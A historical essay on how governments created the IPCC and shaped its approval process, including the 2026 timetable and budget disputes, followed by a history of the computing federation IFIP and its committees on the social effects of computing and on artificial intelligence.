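UNEP's Governing Council gave its support on 17 June. In UNEP's *Global climate change* (1987), the council urged Tolba to respond positively to WMO and described the mechanism as "ad hoc", to be set up after consultation with governments. So by mid-1987 governments had chosen the kind of body they wanted, but it had no name, members or budget, and they had not committed to keeping it for long.

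How much of this was America's doing? Agrawala writes that the United States helped to shape the Congress resolution and strongly influenced the Executive Council's. Officials in Washington agreed. The U.S. State Department's *Environment Health and Natural Resources Issues* (1989), a set of briefing notes for the incoming Secretary of State, has the line that the United States "played a lead role in bringing the IPCC into being". (In January 2026, President Trump withdrew the United States from the panel, as the National Security Archive (2026) reports.)

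American influence explains the wording of the resolutions better than it explains why other governments supported them. Zillman's account suggests that many delegations wanted an assessment anyway. Any serious response to warming would affect energy and land use, so governments had more reason to supervise the experts than they had with ozone. They had also just seen from ozone that an environmental assessment could have political consequences. Peter Usher, who had advised Tolba on ozone, told Agrawala that the informal, science-led approach of the early ozone work could not be repeated, because "politics caught up with ozone, climate change was born in politics".

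### Designing the panel

For several months after the resolutions, officials worked out the details in private, mostly in the United States. Agrawala admits that much of this process remains "shrouded in mystery". He traces one important proposal to the National Climate Program Office, where Bo Döös was working with Alan Hecht, who co-wrote the 1995 history. Döös modelled an "Intergovernmental Panel on the Assessment of Climate Change" on the panel that had steered GARP's global experiment. After several agencies had commented, the draft included members from every region and allowed international organisations to attend as observers.

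The US government never formally sent this draft to WMO, partly because its permanent representative there resisted the idea. WMO staff already knew the proposal well, so they took it over and discussed it with UNEP. On 25 March 1988, WMO's Secretary-General, G. O. P. Obasi, wrote to member governments asking whether they wanted a place on an "Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change".

That same month, William Nitze of the State Department explained the American position at a special session of UNEP's council in Nairobi. According to the National Security Archive, he strongly supported an intergovernmental panel but said that the United States needed to know more about the effects of climate change and the possible responses before it would consider a convention. He also reminded the meeting that UNEP could not enact or enforce environmental laws, which was a job for individual countries.

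In 1988, WMO's Executive Council formally agreed to establish the panel. The terms in WMO's *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (1988) corrected several weaknesses of the AGGG. The panel would report to the governing bodies of WMO and UNEP, and governments alone would choose their representatives. The council recommended that representatives be as senior as possible and include people who knew about science, the environment and policy. Anyone chosen from a national weather service should preferably rank as high as the country's permanent representative at WMO, usually the service's director. The council also asked governments to consider appointing expert advisers to support their representatives.

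### Why there were three working groups

In 1987 WMO's council asked for assessments of climate change and its impacts. By the summer of 1988, WMO and UNEP had added "realistic response strategies". This was significant because the panel could have confined itself to the physical science, as some American assessments of the late 1970s and 1980s largely had.

Agrawala explains the case for both broad and narrow assessments. A broad assessment can reveal gaps between disciplines, and it deals with questions that governments have to decide. But it takes longer and costs more. Scientists could also say much more about how greenhouse gases warm the planet than economists could about the cost of the damage or of preventing it. A report that covered everything might therefore weaken the authority of its firmest findings. A narrow report would avoid this but give ministers little information about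 what they could do.

He credits much of the decision to N. Sundararaman, an American aviation scientist on loan to WMO. Sundararaman had begun his career on the Climate Impact Assessment Program, a broad US government study of the early 1970s, and thought the new panel should work the same way. He helped draft the Executive Council's 1987 resolution, argued for the broad approach with former colleagues in US agencies, and became the panel's secretary in May 1988. A more general reason to be comprehensive was also that this would be the first official international assessment of climate change by governments.

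Malta then tried to widen the panel's work further. On 26 October 1988, two weeks before the panel's first session, it proposed a UN General Assembly resolution that would have the panel review the relevant treaties and suggest elements for a climate convention, as well as assess science, impacts and responses. Sundararaman's background papers for the session therefore raised the possibility of five working groups. Tolba settled the matter by suggesting three in his opening speech, "Warming: Warning". Most delegations supported him, and the panel later gave the legal questions to the group on responses.

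### The first session and the General Assembly

The panel met in Geneva from 9 to 11 November 1988, with 35 governments represented. According to the IPCC's *Report of the First Session* (1988), James Bruce formally opened the meeting. He was by then WMO's acting deputy head, and had chaired the Villach conference three years earlier. Only one environmental campaign group attended. Many of the others had gone to a conference in Hamburg to pursue their own climate agenda, which suggests they didn't yet expect the panel to matter much.

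The delegations elected Bolin chairman. Agrawala thinks Bolin was acceptable partly because the panel's backers wanted different things, so no group could install its own candidate, but all could accept an independent scientist. Bolin's reputation then made it easier to recruit other good scientists.

Governments had negotiated the leadership of the three working groups in advance. Hecht and Tirpak list the countries involved.

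| Working group | Chair | Other countries with leading roles |
|---|---|---|
| I: the science of climate change | John Houghton, United Kingdom | Brazil, Senegal |
| II: environmental, social and economic impacts | Yuri Izrael, Soviet Union | Australia, Japan |
| III: response strategies | Frederick Bernthal, United States | Canada, China, Malta, Netherlands, Zimbabwe |

Houghton and Izrael were both meteorologists with long experience of WMO. Bernthal was a State Department official, which shows that the American government thought differently about the third group. The American scientific agencies had wanted their country to chair Working Group I, while the State Department and the EPA wanted the policy group. After hours of argument, at home and with other governments, the United States took the policy group, where officials would discuss any future treaty. In January 1989 the agencies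 were still disputing who should lead it. According to State Department notes, officials had put off the decision and left the department in charge for the time being.

The UN General Assembly endorsed the panel in Resolution 43/53. A legal journal's reprint of UNEP's *Governing Council Decision on Global Climate Change* (1989) dates the resolution to 6 December 1988. Agrawala gives January 1989, which may be when the UN issued the text. The Assembly adopted much of what Malta had wanted. It asked the heads of WMO and UNEP to produce recommendations, through the panel, on existing legal instruments and on elements for a possible climate convention.

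At the first IPCC Bureau meeting, in February 1989, Malta's delegation pointed out that Working Group III's plans appeared to leave out the legal questions, and offered to provide an outline for working out a convention. After considerable discussion, the Bureau gave the job to the working group's steering committee. The panel, which some American agencies had supported as a way to put off a convention, now had instructions to help prepare one.

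### Toronto and the hot summer did not cause the decision

People often tell this story in a different order. Michael Oppenheimer, who helped organise the 1987 workshops, wrote in 1989 that the Toronto conference gave impetus to the IPCC's formation. An annotated bibliography on climate governance from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, mentions the North American heat wave and drought of 1988 as a catalyst for action just before describing the panel's creation.

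Governments had asked for the panel a year before the Toronto conference, when UNEP's council also listed Toronto among the events that Tolba should support in 1988. WMO wrote to governments in March 1988 inviting them to join. The best-known moment of the hot summer came on 23 June, when the NASA climate scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99 per cent certain that the decade's unusual warmth was not due to chance. By the time the Toronto conference opened four days later, the panel was far enough along for the participants to call on governments to support it. Both accounts are easy to believe despite this timeline, because the panel first met less than five months after the conference.

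The US government was also unenthusiastic about the Toronto conference. Hecht and Tirpak write that it at first refused to attend and then distanced itself from the conclusions. The conference therefore seems unlikely to have persuaded American officials to back a panel they had proposed themselves.

The conference and the weather may still have made the panel more important, and Agrawala accepts that they could have increased interest in its work. Climate also became an issue in the American presidential election. In September 1988 the Republican candidate, George Bush, promised to meet the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect".

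### Could governments have acted differently?

Agrawala tests his explanation by considering three other things that governments or their advisers could have done after the evidence began to build up.

Governments could have signed a convention straight after Villach, as Tolba wanted. Agrawala argues that politics stopped them, rather than weak science, because the scientists at Villach could not commit any government to restructuring its energy industry. Most agencies in Washington opposed even opening negotiations, which supports his view. Yet a convention like Vienna's would have required almost nothing of the governments that signed it. The officials probably worried about what would follow, because the ozone talks were already moving towards binding limits. Even on ozone, ten years passed between the first hearings in Congress and the convention.

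The sponsors could instead have strengthened the AGGG with money, a clear mandate and a duty to report. The ozone assessments of the 1980s offer some support for this approach, since they had little government involvement and still helped to produce a treaty. Agrawala doubts that it would have worked for climate, because chlorofluorocarbons matter far less to an economy than energy and land do. The Department of Energy could also have repeated its complaint about Villach, that governments had not prepared the report, against any AGGG report, however well funded.

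Agrawala thinks the evidence was too weak in the 1970s for governments to create an intergovernmental panel, and that the earliest real opportunity came right after Villach in 1985. He thinks that with perfect hindsight the sponsors could have skipped the AGGG, but he is impressed by how quickly they improved on it.

Skipping it might have saved little time, perhaps a year at most. Twenty months passed between Villach and the Executive Council's resolution, and another seventeen before the panel met. The council meets every year, so it could in principle have acted in 1986. But the American agencies were still arguing about Tolba's letter that year, and the full WMO Congress, where many delegations asked for an assessment, was not due until 1987.

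### A way to delay a treaty or to get one?

There is good evidence that some officials wanted delay. Hecht and Tirpak write that certain agencies saw the assessment as a way to "buy time", and they add in a note that they attended the meeting and have a clear record of it. They were working for the EPA by 1995, which may have biased them against the agencies that had opposed a convention. But Nitze took much the same position in public in Nairobi.

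Some of the panel's supporters wanted it as a delaying tactic, but the State Department and the EPA had the opposite aim.

If the panel was meant to cause delay, it caused little. The Bureau planned to complete the first assessment by August 1990, less than two years after the panel's first session. According to a United Nations document of 1989, the governing bodies of WMO and UNEP had already asked their executive heads to begin preparing for negotiations on a framework convention, without waiting for the assessment. Negotiations opened in February 1991, and 154 countries signed the convention at Rio in June 1992.

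Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired most of the negotiations, made the strongest claim for the panel. He told Agrawala that the convention would "definitely not" have been possible without the IPCC. He thought the panel's intergovernmental form had educated many government officials about climate and made them more willing to negotiate. Working Group III had also discussed possible elements of a convention, so the negotiators did not have to start from scratch. Agrawala considers Ripert a fairly neutral witness because he was a diplomat without a scientific stake in the panel, but Ripert had been involved in the IPCC himself, as chair of its committee on the participation of developing countries.

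The timing also makes his claim look a little too strong. According to Hecht and Tirpak, the American attitude to a convention reversed after the presidential election of November 1988, when the panel had barely met and had published no findings. The new president's campaign promises, and perhaps the hot summer, explain that change better. Hecht and Tirpak say that the panel's scientific report triggered the convention process, but WMO and UNEP had asked for preparations the year before the report appeared.

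The panel's meetings may have mattered more than its report at this stage. In March 1988 Nitze told governments that the United States was not ready to consider a framework convention. In August 1989 he prepared a memorandum for the American delegation to Working Group III outlining possible elements of one, with the Vienna Convention as the model. The panel did not change the American position by itself, but it gave officials a place to work on a treaty once their government was willing.

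The officials who feared an expensive treaty still got much of what they wanted. During the negotiations, the United States rejected binding targets and timetables for cutting emissions, largely because of their forecast cost to the economy. European governments wanted such targets but accepted a convention without them.

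## How the IPCC gets governments to accept scientific findings

Scientists write the chapters of an IPCC report, but governments settle the outline, nominate many of the authors, comment on the drafts and approve the summary line by line. The US Department of Energy therefore could not complain, as it had about Villach, that governments had no part in the report.

The panel developed this procedure gradually. For the first assessment, published in 1990, the working groups on science and impacts each chose their own form of peer review. The group on responses, which lawyers and negotiators dominated, had no peer review. Agrawala dates the formal rules to 1993, by which time American fossil-fuel lobbyists had begun attacking the panel and negotiators needed reports that their governments would accept.

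### From the outline to the final draft

Under the rules in IPCC (2018), which governments last amended in 2013, a report starts with a scoping meeting, where invited experts draft an outline. Member governments then decide in plenary whether to go ahead, and agree the outline, timetable and budget. The outline lists only chapter titles and bullet points, but governments argue over it because it determines what the authors will cover. De Pryck writes in *Governmental Approval* that some governments have opposed the term "fossil fuel" at this stage.

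Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors. Each working group's bureau, made up of scientists elected by governments, selects the authors and can add people whom nobody nominated. Every chapter team should include at least one author from a developing country, and normally two or more.

The authors write a first draft, and outside experts normally get eight weeks to review it. The second draft goes to governments as well as experts, and each government sends back a single set of comments. When the report is finished, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

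For the 1995 report on impacts, 700 experts from 58 countries took part in the first round of review, with 20 to 60 on each chapter. Agrawala, who worked on that assessment, found weaknesses in the review process. American industry groups sent in identical comments through several channels, including the official US government review. Reviewers who agreed with a finding rarely wrote to say so, so a few objections could lead authors to change a finding most reviewers accepted.

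Authors could also ignore their critics. In 1995 a chapter on the social costs of climate change valued a human life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in developing ones. That July, government delegates refused to approve the working group's report, which had never happened before. Agrawala thinks closer supervision of how authors handled comments could have prevented the trouble. The figures had passed expert review, so political scrutiny was of some use here.

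### The summary and the chapters

Governments "approve" a report's summary for policymakers, which means that they discuss and agree on every line. They only "accept" the chapters, which means that they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not discussed them line by line. The cover of a full report therefore carries a notice that the working group has accepted it "but not approved in detail". The authors remain responsible for the chapters, but after acceptance they may change them only to make minor edits or to keep them consistent with the summary.

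Governments have the most control over the summary, which is the part most people read. Ministers and journalists quote it, and few people besides reviewers and specialists read a whole chapter.

The summary has to be short because approval is so slow. Hughes recounts in *The Politics of Approval* that John Houghton, who chaired the science group, brought a 40-page text to the approval session for the first assessment. Delegates contested every line and sometimes every word. The 40 pages became a separate technical summary, and the much shorter executive summary became the document for policymakers.

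### How a sentence gets through

An approval session usually lasts a week. Delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, facing the authors, who sit on a podium, and go through the draft one sentence at a time. If a few delegations object to a sentence, they may discuss it with the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the room. If many object, the chair can set up a contact group, led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country, which may meet for days. The sentence then returns to the full session and passes when nobody asks to speak. If the disagreement persists, delegates can record it in a footnote or the minutes, or delete the sentence.

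The best-known sentence to go through an approval session comes from the 1995 assessment. When Working Group I met in Madrid that November, the scientists wanted to say that the balance of evidence suggested an "appreciable" human influence on the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait led the objections, and the delegates tried many other adjectives before accepting Bolin's suggestion, "discernible".

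Replacing "appreciable" with "discernible" weakened the sentence and changed its subject from the size of the influence to whether scientists could detect it. The research behind the sentence was mostly about detection, so the compromise was arguably more accurate. According to Agrawala, environmentalists and governments still took up the sentence as a rallying cry, and the chief American negotiator, Tim Wirth, used it to argue for a legally binding treaty.

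Authors have some power in these sessions, because the panel would face severe criticism if delegates changed the science without the authors' consent. In 2014 governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the synthesis report, which combines the findings of the three working groups. The philosopher John Broome, one of the authors, recalled that the authors threatened to resign, which made the delegates "suddenly more cooperative". The two sides agreed the next day.

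### Trained officials and the 1992 convention

Jean Ripert, who chaired the treaty talks, thought the 1992 convention depended on what officials had learned through the IPCC, and attendance figures give his view some support. Only 14 countries from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, came to the panel's first session in 1988. There were 48 by August 1990, when the panel completed its first assessment, and 98 by 1995. But in *Analysing the IPCC as Actors, Activities and Forms of Authority*, Hughes estimates that about half of the 195 members regularly send anyone to plenary sessions and about a quarter are really engaged. So the panel may be educating officials from about 50 governments, which is still far more than the AGGG ever reached.

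The 1990 report also gave the negotiators findings to work from. The science group warned in its summary that, without controls on emissions, the world would warm faster over the next century than it had in the past 10,000 years. Agrawala writes that, by most accounts, this statement was very influential in getting governments to negotiate. Bolin then addressed every session of the negotiating committee. Just before the 1992 Rio summit, the IPCC reaffirmed its main findings in an update. The summaries on impacts and responses had much less effect, because the experts agreed less and many of their conclusions involved value judgements.

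At the meeting in Sundsvall, Sweden, that completed the assessment, governments would not accept the overall synthesis Bolin had written. The American delegation wanted more emphasis on uncertainty, the Soviet delegation wanted the possible benefits to farming mentioned, and Brazil brought a new study disputing how much tropical deforestation contributed. A British diplomat remembered the meeting ending at four in the morning, a day late, with delegates shouting at each other on the podium. The governments settled for long extracts from the science summary and some of the less controversial conclusions of the other two groups.

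Some large developing countries, particularly Brazil and Mexico, distrusted the panel because they had played little part in the first assessment. They considered climate change a question of development as well as science, and they pressed the UN General Assembly to take charge of the treaty talks, which it did in 1990. The IPCC lost its role in drafting a convention, but this probably helped its scientific reputation, since it no longer had to both assess the evidence and negotiate over it.

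### Can a government disown what it approved?

Rajendra Pachauri, then the panel's chairman, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership" of the latest report because they had approved it. In theory, a government that has approved a summary can't dispute the same findings when it negotiates a treaty.

Approval does not bind a government that is willing to distance itself from a report in public, as the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming showed. The United States allowed the summary to be approved, but had the minutes record that this did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At that year's UN climate conference, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a text "welcoming" the report. Approval may matter more to people outside governments. De Pryck notes that campaigners have used the approved summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits.

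### Are the findings too cautious?

Every approved sentence has to be acceptable both to oil exporters and to islands that the sea may cover, so the wording is likely to be cautious. De Pryck cites research showing that in the panel's early years Saudi and American delegates often tried to turn discussion towards what scientists still did not know. Some authors also leave out statements they expect governments to reject, and comparing the draft with the approved text would not reveal these omissions.

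Houghton, however, wrote in 2007 that no delegate had ever added or changed wording in a summary for political reasons. He had chaired the science group for years and had an obvious interest in saying so. His claim is also hard to reconcile with what happened in 2014, when several governments fought over a graph of emissions by countries' income group and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked, both in the summary on reducing emissions. Either could have affected the negotiations for the Paris Agreement. Some authors complained that the result was a summary by policymakers instead of one for them.

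Satellites recorded a sea-level rise of about 3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2011, more than the roughly 2 millimetres implied by the IPCC's central projections for those years. But the 1990 report expected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued unchecked, and the actual rate since then has been nearer 0.2°C. The temperature comparison is imperfect because greenhouse gases increased more slowly than the scenario assumed, partly because of the ozone treaty. Still, the overall record does not look like systematic understatement. Delegates are also unlikely to be responsible for either error, because the projections came from the scientists' own work.

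Agrawala concedes that the panel's conclusions are vaguer than those of Villach or Toronto, but thinks they are much easier to defend scientifically. This seems right for the physical science. The procedure is easier to criticize on responsibility and policy, where governments have weakened or removed statements about which countries emit the most and which policies have worked. Governments can keep such material out of the summary, but the authors can still publish it in the chapters.

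### The timetable of the seventh assessment

A full assessment takes six or seven years, and treaty negotiators have complained about the wait since the 1990s. In 1994 Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, who had succeeded Ripert, said negotiators were waiting for scientific input and that the panel had told him it could not produce work "by client's request". The panel responded with shorter special reports, and with technical papers that took about six months. These papers drew on assessments governments had already approved, so they did not need another line-by-line approval.

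The current dispute is also about timing, but it is between governments. The seventh assessment began in July 2023, and in January 2024 governments agreed to publish its synthesis report in 2029, according to *Q&A* (Keating, 2026). They have been unable to agree on when to publish the three working group reports that come before it. Many want all three in 2028, in time for the second "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends at a climate summit late that year. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the loudest supporters of a later date for the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions.

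Governments met in Addis Ababa in October 2026 and failed to agree for the sixth time. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four options that remained at the end.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
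| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The options differ by less than a year. The countries that want more time argue that a fast schedule would leave developing countries too little time to review the drafts. Bomzan, who writes for a network of campaign groups sympathetic to this view, notes that the authors were selected only in August 2025. Bomzan reports that the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. If so, only the physical science report would be ready for that phase under all four options, although ministers could still use the other reports at the summit.

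Developing countries are divided. Carbon Brief's October *Q&A* (2026) quotes a climate envoy from a Pacific island state who called the delay a "travesty". Long disputes also shut out the smallest delegations. A 2025 session in Hangzhou overran by more than 30 hours, and many delegates from small islands and the poorest countries had to leave before the final decisions (Carbon Brief, *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*).

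The argument then spread to the budget, because some governments objected that certain spending plans favoured one timetable. Without an agreed budget for 2027, the secretariat could not have spent even the money it already had. Governments agreed a partial budget at an online meeting in the first week of December 2026. The panel's chairman, Jim Skea, called it a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's December *Q&A* (2026). More than 30 African countries had warned beforehand about unreliable electricity and internet connections. A negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten had managed to join.

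Governments again postponed a decision on the timetable, this time until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said in April that publishing all the reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. If he was right, the failure to agree has largely given the countries that wanted a later date what they were seeking.

### The American withdrawal

The IPCC depends on voluntary contributions, and it lost a large donor when the United States withdrew in January 2026. It could lose expertise as well. American scientists made up 14 per cent of those who drafted the summaries for the last two assessments, a larger share than any other country's, according to Hughes. They can still take part, because observer organisations may also nominate authors. The next summaries may be easier to approve without American delegates in the room, but the American government will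 not have agreed to them.

The deadlock over the timetable began two years before the withdrawal, so the withdrawal did not cause it. When a government leaves, the panel loses that government's money and officials. The countries that have held up the seventh assessment are all still members, and they can delay everyone else's work because the panel decides by consensus.

In 1997 Agrawala suggested letting a large majority approve the summaries, so that one or two governments could not stall or dilute them. A similar rule for timetables and budgets might have ended the present dispute in 2024. But governments that lost a vote would have less reason to treat the reports as their own, and those that benefit from consensus would have to agree to give it up.

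## IFIP: computing's international federation, without governments

Computer scientists had an international organisation twenty-five years before the Villach conference of 1985. The International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP) grew out of a conference that UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, held in Paris in June 1959. The founders kept governments out, and for more than a decade the federation dealt almost entirely with technical subjects. From 1974 some of its members worried seriously about what computers might do to society, though mainly about jobs, privacy and the treatment of workers.

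### The Paris conference of 1959

The idea came from Isaac Auerbach, an American computer engineer, at a conference in Boston in November 1955. In his account, quoted in IFIP's *Obituaries*, he and some colleagues were talking as if all the progress in computing were happening in the United States. He suggested a meeting where people from many countries could exchange information. An American committee of computing societies took the proposal to UNESCO, which called in a group of experts in December 1957. The State Department appointed Auerbach the official American delegate.

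In *The First “World Computer Congress”, Paris, 1959*, Domolki recalls attending as a young member of the team building Hungary's first electronic computer. He says more than 1,700 people from 37 countries attended. National groups had screened 163 proposed papers, and 60 were accepted for the plenary sessions.

Most of the programme was about designing computers and using them for scientific calculation, but "pattern recognition and machine learning" was one of the five main topics and took up a day and a half. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon reported on a program meant to solve problems of any kind, and Herbert Gelernter on one that proved theorems in geometry. Three British researchers gave a paper called "Experiments in machine learning and thinking". This first world conference on computing took place a year before Norbert Wiener published his warning.

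UNESCO's *Handbook International Conference on Information Processing* (1959) describes the meeting as non-governmental. The participants attended as individuals, as the scientists at Villach later did. But the rules barred any proposal that needed a vote, which made it hard to issue a joint statement like the one from Villach.

### Why the founders kept governments out

Pierre Auger, who directed UNESCO's natural sciences division, told the experts in 1957 that UNESCO's policy was to start such activities but not to continue them, so they would need their own organisation if they wanted more conferences. Nine of them formed a committee, which met in the late afternoons and evenings after the day's UNESCO business.

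One of their first questions was whether governments should be the members. Auerbach gives two reasons against it in *Recollections of the Founding President*. He had seen how slowly government bureaucracies worked, and he knew that many Americans did not want another organisation on the UN model. The committee knew that government grants would have made the finances much easier, but it chose a federation of national technical societies "without much debate". Writing in 1985, Auerbach still thought the decision "superbly correct".

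The Cold War gave him some grounds for thinking so. At the committee's last meeting, on 18 June 1959, an observer from the Polish Academy of Sciences asked for a veto for the countries that had one in the UN Security Council. Auerbach spent the coffee break explaining to A. A. Dorodnicyn of the Soviet academy that the federation would be a professional body, not a small United Nations. Dorodnicyn accepted this, the matter was settled, and he later served as the federation's president. The separation from governments was less complete in the East, where state academies joined in place of professional societies.

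The committee argued for about a year over whether the federation should be permanent. Some of the academics thought a few conferences would be enough and wanted to limit the federation's life to ten years. They saw the computer as a tool for their own research, not as a field of study, and thought computing did not need international co-operation the way astronomy and geology did. Auerbach believed that the computer would be the most important technical development of the century, and most of the committee sided with him.

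The academics were wrong to expect that the federation wouldn't last, since it still exists, but they had noticed an important difference between weather forecasting and computing. A forecaster in Paris needs that morning's readings from other countries, while a programmer there could write a good program without any foreign data. Governments therefore had a stronger practical reason to own and pay for a shared weather organisation than a computing one. UNESCO was also trying to involve governments in computing through a provisional International Computation Centre in Rome, the forerunner of the IBI, but the scientists who organised the Paris conference put their effort into IFIP.

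### Money, congresses and committees

Thirteen national societies had approved the statutes by 1 January 1960, and IFIP came into legal existence. IFIP had $2,758.13 in the bank when its Council first met, in Rome that June. Its first annual budget was $2,200; WMO had been spending more than a hundred times that in the early 1950s. Each society could choose to pay IFIP $250, $500 or $1,000 a year, and only the American and Soviet members chose the highest rate.

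UNESCO gave $5,000, more than twice the new federation's annual budget, towards organising the next congress. It had already funded the Paris conference and supplied secretarial help, and one of its officials, Jean Mussard, wrote the first draft of the statutes.

After that, IFIP funded itself. Auerbach insisted that each congress make a surplus, mainly from exhibitors' fees, and that the federation take a royalty on its publications. He was proud that it never had to borrow. Its income therefore depended on what people would pay to attend, exhibit or read. IFIP had no sponsor like UNEP, which paid for most of the carbon dioxide assessment.

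The federation was a "society of societies", with one member per country and no individual members. National representatives met once a year in a General Assembly, and a smaller Council met twice a year. The congresses were at first held every three years and grew quickly. Leslie and Kreps, in *Current Directions in ICT and Society*, report 3,000 people from 41 countries at Munich in 1962 and 5,000 from 50 countries at New York in 1965. Attendance later fell, and according to a 1995 IFIP newsletter, the previous two congresses had each drawn fewer than 1,200 people. By then specialists had many other conferences to attend.

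Most of IFIP's continuing work took place in technical committees, each with several working groups of volunteers. The first committee compiled a multilingual glossary of computing terms, and committees on software and education followed in 1962. IFIP's projects included Algol 68, a programming language that widely influenced later ones. The education committee also worked with UNESCO on a computer science curriculum.

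The original statutes gave IFIP three aims: to organise conferences, to set up international committees for "special tasks", and to advance the interests of its member societies. In 1985 Auerbach wrote that these were still its main objectives. None of them was to review evidence for governments. Under the statutes, a committee for special tasks could probably have written an assessment of some danger from computers, much as SCOPE's volunteers did for nuclear winter, but nobody had the job of asking for one.

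The federation had no good way to reach governments. The UN placed IFIP on a roster of about 1,000 non-governmental organisations that may make "occasional and useful contributions". IFIP's representatives mostly came from professional societies, while WMO's came from government agencies, and IFIP's founders had wanted its General Assembly to be apolitical.

### The 1974 Vienna conference and the committee on society

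In 1965, the year I. J. Good published his essay on an "ultraintelligent machine", IFIP's New York congress had nothing on its programme about the social effects of computing. Heinz Zemanek, an Austrian computer pioneer who became IFIP's president in 1971, wanted the federation to take up the subject. He tried to organise a conference on people and computers in 1972 and failed. In 1973 he sought a "non technical" committee, and in April 1974 his conference, "Human Choice and Computers", took place in Vienna.

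Zemanek's conference brought together computer specialists, trade unionists and social scientists. After four plenary papers, they split into eight groups of about 16 people, with all three professions in each. Each group met for six two-hour seminars. The discussions were difficult. The computer specialists were surprised that other people did not regard their inventions as neutral. The trade unionists wanted to talk about large social questions and had little interest in improving workplaces that used computers. Some participants suspected that the sociologists' theories were a covert attack by management.

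They still agreed to recommend that computer professionals learn some humanities and management, explain the human effects of their work to outsiders, and check innovations for possible problems. They also recommended that organisations align their codes of practice with one another. Kreps and Fletcher, in *The impact of Human Choice and Computers and Technical Committee 9*, summarise the consensus as the view that human needs must come before technological and economic ones.

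In Vienna, IFIP held a meeting somewhat like Villach, where people from different fields agreed on a set of recommendations. The main difference was that the Vienna participants mostly addressed their own profession, while the Villach scientists addressed governments and the conference's three sponsors. The Vienna participants closed by asking IFIP to set up a committee to follow up the recommendations.

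The General Assembly approved the new body, Technical Committee 9, in 1976. The next year the committee set up two working groups, one on work and one on social accountability. Its first chairman, Calvin Gotlieb of the University of Toronto, gave a keynote called "Computers – A Gift of Fire" to the 1980 congress. He thought the effect of microprocessors on industrial jobs was much more serious than that of computers on privacy. He also warned that using computers to make decisions could produce systems that were too rigid and, especially in government, procedures that failed to meet human needs.

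The committee held its third conference in Stockholm from 2 to 5 September 1985, five weeks before Villach. Its theme was national computer policies. In his introduction to the proceedings, the chairman, Harold Sackman, ranked the committee's nine objectives. Protecting the rights of individuals came first, followed by jobs and the quality of life, solving problems that crossed borders, and international research on the social effects of computing. Holding professionals accountable to society was fifth, followed by spreading the benefits of computing to everyone, protecting the rights of groups, joint planning between countries, and education.

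An international assessment of machine intelligence could easily have counted as international research, problem solving or joint planning. Sackman listed "robotics and artificial intelligence" among the coming research concerns. Members discussed military computing, including the American "Star Wars" plan for missile defence, which was a sensitive subject for the United States representative.

But the committee was in no condition to run a large study. Kreps and Fletcher describe the Stockholm meeting as an intensely heated debate about the basic relationship between people and technology. The working group on social accountability had separate American and European halves, and at times the American half did nothing. Its parent committee appointed reviewers to help decide whether to close the working group. The group survived, but all its members were volunteers with other jobs.

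### Two groups for artificial intelligence

IFIP set up a separate committee on artificial intelligence, Technical Committee 12, in 1989. According to IFIP TC12, its original aim was to promote AI research and exchanges with other parts of computing. It first met in Bruges in 1991. Its early working groups dealt with knowledge representation, machine learning, reasoning, natural language and the development of applications. AI researchers already had their own journals, conferences and international organisations, so one of the committee's main objectives was to show them that IFIP had something to add. Because it was trying to win these researchers over, the committee was not well placed to start by warning the world about their work.

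The social side went to the older committee, which around 1990 formed a working group on the social implications of AI and virtual worlds. The group's title no longer mentions AI. An undated list in IFIP TC9's *Working Groups* calls it "Virtuality and Society", and it is now "Our Digital Lives".

Under this division, the people who understood the programs best had a remit to promote AI, while those with a remit to consider its effects had many other subjects to cover. The committees could have worked around this, because IFIP allowed them to overlap and to form joint groups.

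### Thirty-two years for a code of ethics

Sackman proposed an international code of ethics for computing at IFIP's General Assembly in New Delhi in 1988, the year the IPCC first met. Don Gotterbarn, who later led the group responsible for the code, explains in a chapter of Leslie and Kreps's volume why the code took until 2020.

Sackman's draft began with ordinary professional duties such as honesty, competence and respect for privacy. Later parts called for national and international laws on intellectual property, telecommunications networks and computer crime. The last part stated desirable human values, which Gotterbarn calls utopian. Critics objected that an international federation should not prescribe laws and cultural changes to its members' countries. After what one account calls "turbulent debate" in Spain in 1992, the General Assembly dropped the draft.

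A task group then analysed nearly 30 existing codes, 21 of them from IFIP's national societies. It found a good deal of agreement on competence, confidentiality and openness. But its members kept asking how anyone could enforce a single code under so many legal systems, and one of them, Jan Holvast, doubted that a universal code could be written. For the next two decades IFIP's ethics specialists mainly encouraged national societies to discuss the subject and advised them on writing their own codes.

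IFIP agreed on a code of ethics once it stopped trying to make binding rules for its member societies. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society based in the United States, revised its own code between 2015 and 2018 with help from several IFIP members. The new version set out shared professional values and left enforcement to each society. IFIP adapted it, and the General Assembly adopted the result in June 2020.

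Under the code, professionals should treat the public good as paramount, so a worried AI researcher could cite it. It could not have served as an assessment, because it contains no findings about what any machine is likely to do. In 1992 the member societies would not accept a document that called for laws against computer crime, which suggests they might also have resisted a report that called on governments to restrict AI research.

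### Machines beyond human control

The committee on society was founded to understand how computing changes society and to encourage responsible policies and professional practice. The AI committee's aims concerned research. Neither set of aims mentioned machines that people might be unable to control.

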